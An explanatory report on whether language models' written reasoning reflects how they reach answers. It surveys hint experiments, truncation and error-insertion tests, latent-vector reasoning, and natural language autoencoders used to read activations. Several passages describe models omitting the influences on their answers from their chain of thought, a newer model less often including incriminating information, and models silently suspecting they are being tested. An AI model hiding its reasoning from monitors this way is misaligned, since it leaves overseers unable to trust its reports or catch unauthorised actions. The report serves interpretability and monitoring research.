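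In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prefer a sequence of questions that researchers return to as evidence accumulates. The questions are whether neurons, features or circuits are the right things to study, whether the network uses the information found there, what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across networks. A single study might answer only one of these.

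They take an example from research on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect does not reliably show what the region itself does. Ablating an attention head could mislead researchers in the same way, even if they reported a precise margin of error and the effect was far larger than in any random network.

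## A model's written reasoning: does the stated reason produce the answer?

The explanations in the earlier cases came from researchers. Many language models also write explanations, setting out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Fortune (2026) reports that companies monitor these texts to catch AI agents taking unauthorised actions. This monitoring only works if the text is related to what the model does.

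A model's written reasoning occasionally contradicts its answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case where Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a maths problem, reached 24 every time, but kept answering 48. They suspected that it had memorised problems paired with wrong answers. Usually, though, the reasoning and the answer agree, and then a reader can't tell from the text whether the reasoning produced the answer.

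### Three structures that look the same

Let Q be the question, R the reason the model writes and Y its answer. Let D be an early decision, meaning a state of the activations, before the model has written anything, that already favours one answer. Any of these structures would make R and Y agree:

- Q → R → Y. The model works out the answer by writing.
- Q → D, with D → R and D → Y. The decision produces both the reason and the answer, and the text has no effect.
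- Q → D, with D → R → Y and also D → Y. The decision affects the answer directly and through the text.

A language model can implement all three. It computes each new word from everything before it, so its answer can depend on both its written reasoning and the activations it computed while reading the question.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases looks like the third structure, with a tool's output in place of the written reason. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, indicated that the model had worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the question. The final answer drew on the tool's result, but more on this earlier number.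 The early answer happened to be right here, but a wrong one could affect the final answer in the same way.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. An early decision is A or B with equal chance. The stated reason supports the decision 95% of the time and the other option 5%. The answer follows the decision with probability 0.8 and the stated reason with probability 0.2.

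If we observe a reason for A, the decision was A with probability 0.95, so the probability of answer A is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96. If we set the reason to A ourselves, the decision is still A half the time, so the probability of answer A is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

| Stated reason | P(answer A), reason observed | P(answer A), reason set | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports A | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
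| Supports B | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| Difference | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The stated reason appears to shift the answer by 92 points, but it causes only 20 points of that shift. The other 72 points are spurious because the model's early decision influences both the reason and the answer.

As with models A and B at the start of this report, we can't learn this from observation alone. If there were no early decision and the answer followed the stated reason 96% of the time, the transcripts would look the same, but all 92 points would be causal.

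We can train a probe to detect the early decision and compare only cases with the same probe reading, but this works only if the probe is extremely accurate. If the probe is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the text, this comparison gives an effect of 0.74 instead of 0.20. The reason departs from the decision in only 5% of cases, so when the reason and the probe disagree, the probe is usually wrong.

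Asking the same question many times works better. The activations on the question are the same in every run, so D stays fixed and the reasons differ only because words are chosen at random. In the illustration, if the decision on some question is A, the answer is A in every run where the reason supports A and in 80% of runs where it supports B, which gives the correct difference of 0.20. However, only one run in twenty contains the unusual reason. In a long text, earlier sentences also affect both the later sentences and the answer, so the runs should branch from the same point in the text.

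### What a real test needs

The more direct approach is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue. R was a yes-or-no variable in the illustration, but a real chain of thought may run to pages, so the experimenter has to decide what to change. Replacing only the last line leaves a text that argues for B and concludes A, and the model may react to the contradiction. Rewriting the whole text avoids that problem but may also change its length and tone, as happened with the rewrites for reward models. If the model would rarely write such a text, its response may reveal little about ordinary runs. Reasoning that the model wrote for the other answer, in another run on the same question, is a more natural replacement.

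Dividing up the spurious part also requires naming the factors behind the early decision, such as a hint in the prompt or a memorised answer. Suppose the illustration includes a hint that points to A or B with equal chance, and the decision follows the hint 70% of the time. Changing the hint from B to A then raises the probability of answer A by 39 points. But the hint's share of the 0.72 is only 0.025 if we restore the hint to its usual distribution first, as the causal order requires. Restoring it changes little because the stated reason already reveals the decision in nearly every case, whatever the hint was. The share measures how much the hint contributes to the misleading association between reason and answer. Measuring the hint's effect on the answer requires changing the hint.

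### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In the best-known experiments, researchers ask a model each question with and without a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only when the cue is present, the cue probably had an effect, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models justified their answers without acknowledging the cues that had influenced those answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in reasoning models. When the models were given hints, their chains of thought mentioned the use of a hint in only 1 to 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

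Other studies give higher figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test of QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. The test used only one set of exam questions and only hints that invite the model to agree with the user. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did. Another 2026 result cited in the same paper suggests one reason, because reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

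These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the hints, the questions and the rule for deciding whether a text mentions a hint. A model may also switch answers by chance. If it switches to the hinted answer on 20 of 100 questions, but would have switched on 4 of those in a rerun without the hint, then in a fifth of the apparent cases the hint had no influence for the text to mention.

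Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar case with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a line of code that gave a reward for even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but when the line was included, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The effect depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

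Hint experiments show that a hint affected the answer and that the written reasoning left it out, but they don't show that the reasoning had no effect. A hint towards B might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the answer might then depend entirely on that argument. Someone monitoring the model would have useful evidence of how it reached B, but couldn't tell why the argument was one-sided.

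Some evidence suggests that omissions are becoming a bigger problem in the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Cutting the reasoning short, or breaking it

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the written reasoning of Claude models affects their answers by intervening on the reasoning. They cut it short and made the model answer at once, inserted mistakes into it, and paraphrased it.

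If the model gives the same answer after the second half of its reasoning is removed, that half wasn't necessary for the answer. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the text influences the answer. In the illustration, replacing the reason with one for the opposite option would change the answer 20% of the time. Paraphrasing tests whether the effect comes from the text's meaning or its exact wording.

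Cutting the text has the same weakness as removing attention heads from GPT-2. A model that relies on the text when it is there may still be able to work out the answer internally without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore inserts errors into the text and measures whether the model's continuation follows them. It observes models bypassing their written reasoning and concludes that the text's causal role depends on how difficult the task is. That makes sense, since a model that can solve a problem without writing has less need for the text.

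Written reasoning may matter less to a model's answers as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The model can therefore answer harder problems without relying on written reasoning, but this doesn't show that it ignores the reasoning it does write.

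The position of a step matters too. One study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* corrupted individual steps and measured how much this changed the margin by which the model favored its answer over the alternatives. The effect vanished 70 to 85% of the way through the text. The earlier steps may already have settled the answer, leaving the last ones to restate it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning is fake. In that case, inserting errors near the end would understate how much the whole text contributes.

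Editing the written reasoning leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Lie to Me* describes an alternative in which researchers make the model unlearn the content of a reasoning step and check whether its prediction changes. If the prediction changes, the answer depends on that knowledge, though the model may use it without relying on the written step.

Developers could also try to make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. Akter and colleagues (2025) train models to be sensitive to changed operations in their reasoning, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. This should strengthen the dependence, but the reasoning could still omit other influences on the answer, such as a hint.

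### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models do part of their reasoning without words, so there is no text to edit for that part. Fortune relays reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique in which some reasoning steps are not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

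Researchers know more about small experimental models. An ordinary language model turns its last activation into a word and then reads that word as its next input. Coconut and CODI, two methods for training such models, skip the word and feed the activation back in, for a fixed number of steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes this as a structural causal model:

Hₜ = fₜ(H₁, …, Hₜ₋₁, x, εₜ), Y = g(H₁, …, H_T, x, ε_y)

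Here x is the problem, Hₜ is the hidden vector at step t, and the ε terms are random factors. Because x appears in the equation for Y, the answer may depend directly on the problem, and the hidden steps may have no effect on the answer.

Earlier studies had found patterns in these vectors that looked like reasoning. On problems that require following links through a graph, Coconut's vectors seemed to hold several paths at once and then narrow to the right one. On arithmetic problems, researchers could read intermediate results from CODI's vectors. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether either pattern depended on the method that supposedly produced it. They used versions of GPT-2 small trained for each task.

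Their main control follows Coconut's training but replaces the fed-back activations with learned filler tokens that are the same for every problem. It produced the same search-like pattern. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, and the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, the filler-token model's activations matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. The patterns are real, but they aren't evidence for the proposed mechanisms.

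The researchers then removed the hidden steps when testing the models. The table gives the accuracy with and without them.

| Model | Graph problems | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

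Coconut and CODI can solve the graph problems without the hidden steps, but they need them for arithmetic. The model with mixed training stages, however, does better at arithmetic without them. Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with hidden steps, so this model may have kept its ability to write its reasoning out. It scores 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained only on written reasoning.

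Removal shows only whether a model can manage without the steps. To see whether the steps have any influence when present, Aswal and colleagues used activation patching, restoring activations from the original problem while the model worked on a different one:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after restoring) / (distance before restoring).

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On graph problems, restoring the hidden steps recovered none of the output. On arithmetic in Coconut and CODI, restoring all the hidden steps together recovered more of the output than any other intervention, even though the rest of the input came from the wrong problem. So the same kind of model can bypass its hidden steps on one task and rely on them on another.

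Aswal and colleagues describe this influence as "graded" rather than present or absent. On graph problems, amplifying the directions to which the model's error is most sensitive changed answers for Coconut and the filler-token model more than amplifying random directions did. But they multiplied the activations along these directions by up to 100, so the result is better evidence of what the hidden steps could do at abnormal strengths than of what they do in an ordinary run. They acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range. Most of their results also come from one very small model with six hidden steps.

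*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests whether changing the vectors that serve as a model's reasoning steps predictably changes its output. According to Aswal and colleagues, it identifies the early vectors as hubs through which researchers can steer the model.

### Translating activations into sentences

If a model's reasons aren't in its text, researchers may be able to read them from its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders for this purpose. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but describe an activation in sentences instead of as a list of active features. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to reproduce h. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training has two stages:

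1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text that stop at random points, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the last word, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for making ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖² small. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty stops the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far.

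After the first stage the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after the second, 60 to 80%.

Nothing in the second stage rewards true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. If the verbaliser wrote "a poem about whales" when, and only when, the text was in French, the reconstructor could learn this code and reproduce the activation, though the description would be false. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem when people treat a chain of thought, which is text trained to accompany a process, as a report of that process.

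Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the exact wording. But the whale code would survive a paraphrase because it doesn't depend on the exact wording.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

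One possible test is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) focuses on false claims whose deletion makes the reconstruction worse. For example, a claim that names the wrong Korean king still lets the reconstructor infer that the text is about Korean history.

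Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, traces part of the problem to the reward. In a simple case where each activation is a single number, one sentence fits −1 and 1 equally well. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both sentences the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they earn the same reward even though they describe different situations. Chen's method instead models the whole range of activations that fit a sentence. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported details. Chen found that these details increase under the original training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

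### The model's knowledge or the translator's?

A translation can also be true without coming from the activation. If the text mentions a country and the translation correctly names that country's currency, the translator may have recognised the country and supplied the currency itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two earlier translation methods. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and no activations. For Llama 3.1, the better translation method and the baseline both averaged 64% on questions of this kind. For Ministral, the better method averaged 61% and the baseline 68%.

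These results show that the questions can't distinguish a translator that reads the model's knowledge from one that reads only the input, but they don't show that the translations came from guesswork. Telling the two apart requires a case where the two models have learned different facts. If only the translator has learned which country a person comes from, a translation that names the country can't be reporting the other model's knowledge. In controlled experiments of this kind by Li and colleagues, the translations often reflected the translator's own knowledge.

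Natural language autoencoders are less prone to one form of guessing, because nobody asks the verbaliser a question that might suggest an answer. But the verbaliser is a copy of the model under study, so it has much the same knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations.

Their stronger evidence comes from interventions. In the odd-number experiment, the translations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one position. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't contain the word "odd", so it can't have worked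 just by making that word more likely.

In another test, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the translation of its activations included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and editing related words in the translation changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited translation had no effect in Opus 4.6. As with the misleading directions in GPT-2, altering the output by changing a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction.

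The researchers also used translations to look for signs that the model suspected a test. They flagged a run if the translation of any of 50 sampled words mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of runs on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never stated the suspicion in writing. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where they tried it. This supports using the rate for comparisons, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time. In one scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the translations didn't show suspicions that the model had stated in writing.

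Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since tested whether translations can reveal that a hint misled a model. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, and other changes reduced the number of false claims. As training continued, results on every evaluation improved at first, but some later got worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the translations, and recommend reading them for themes and checking any hypothesis with other methods. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.
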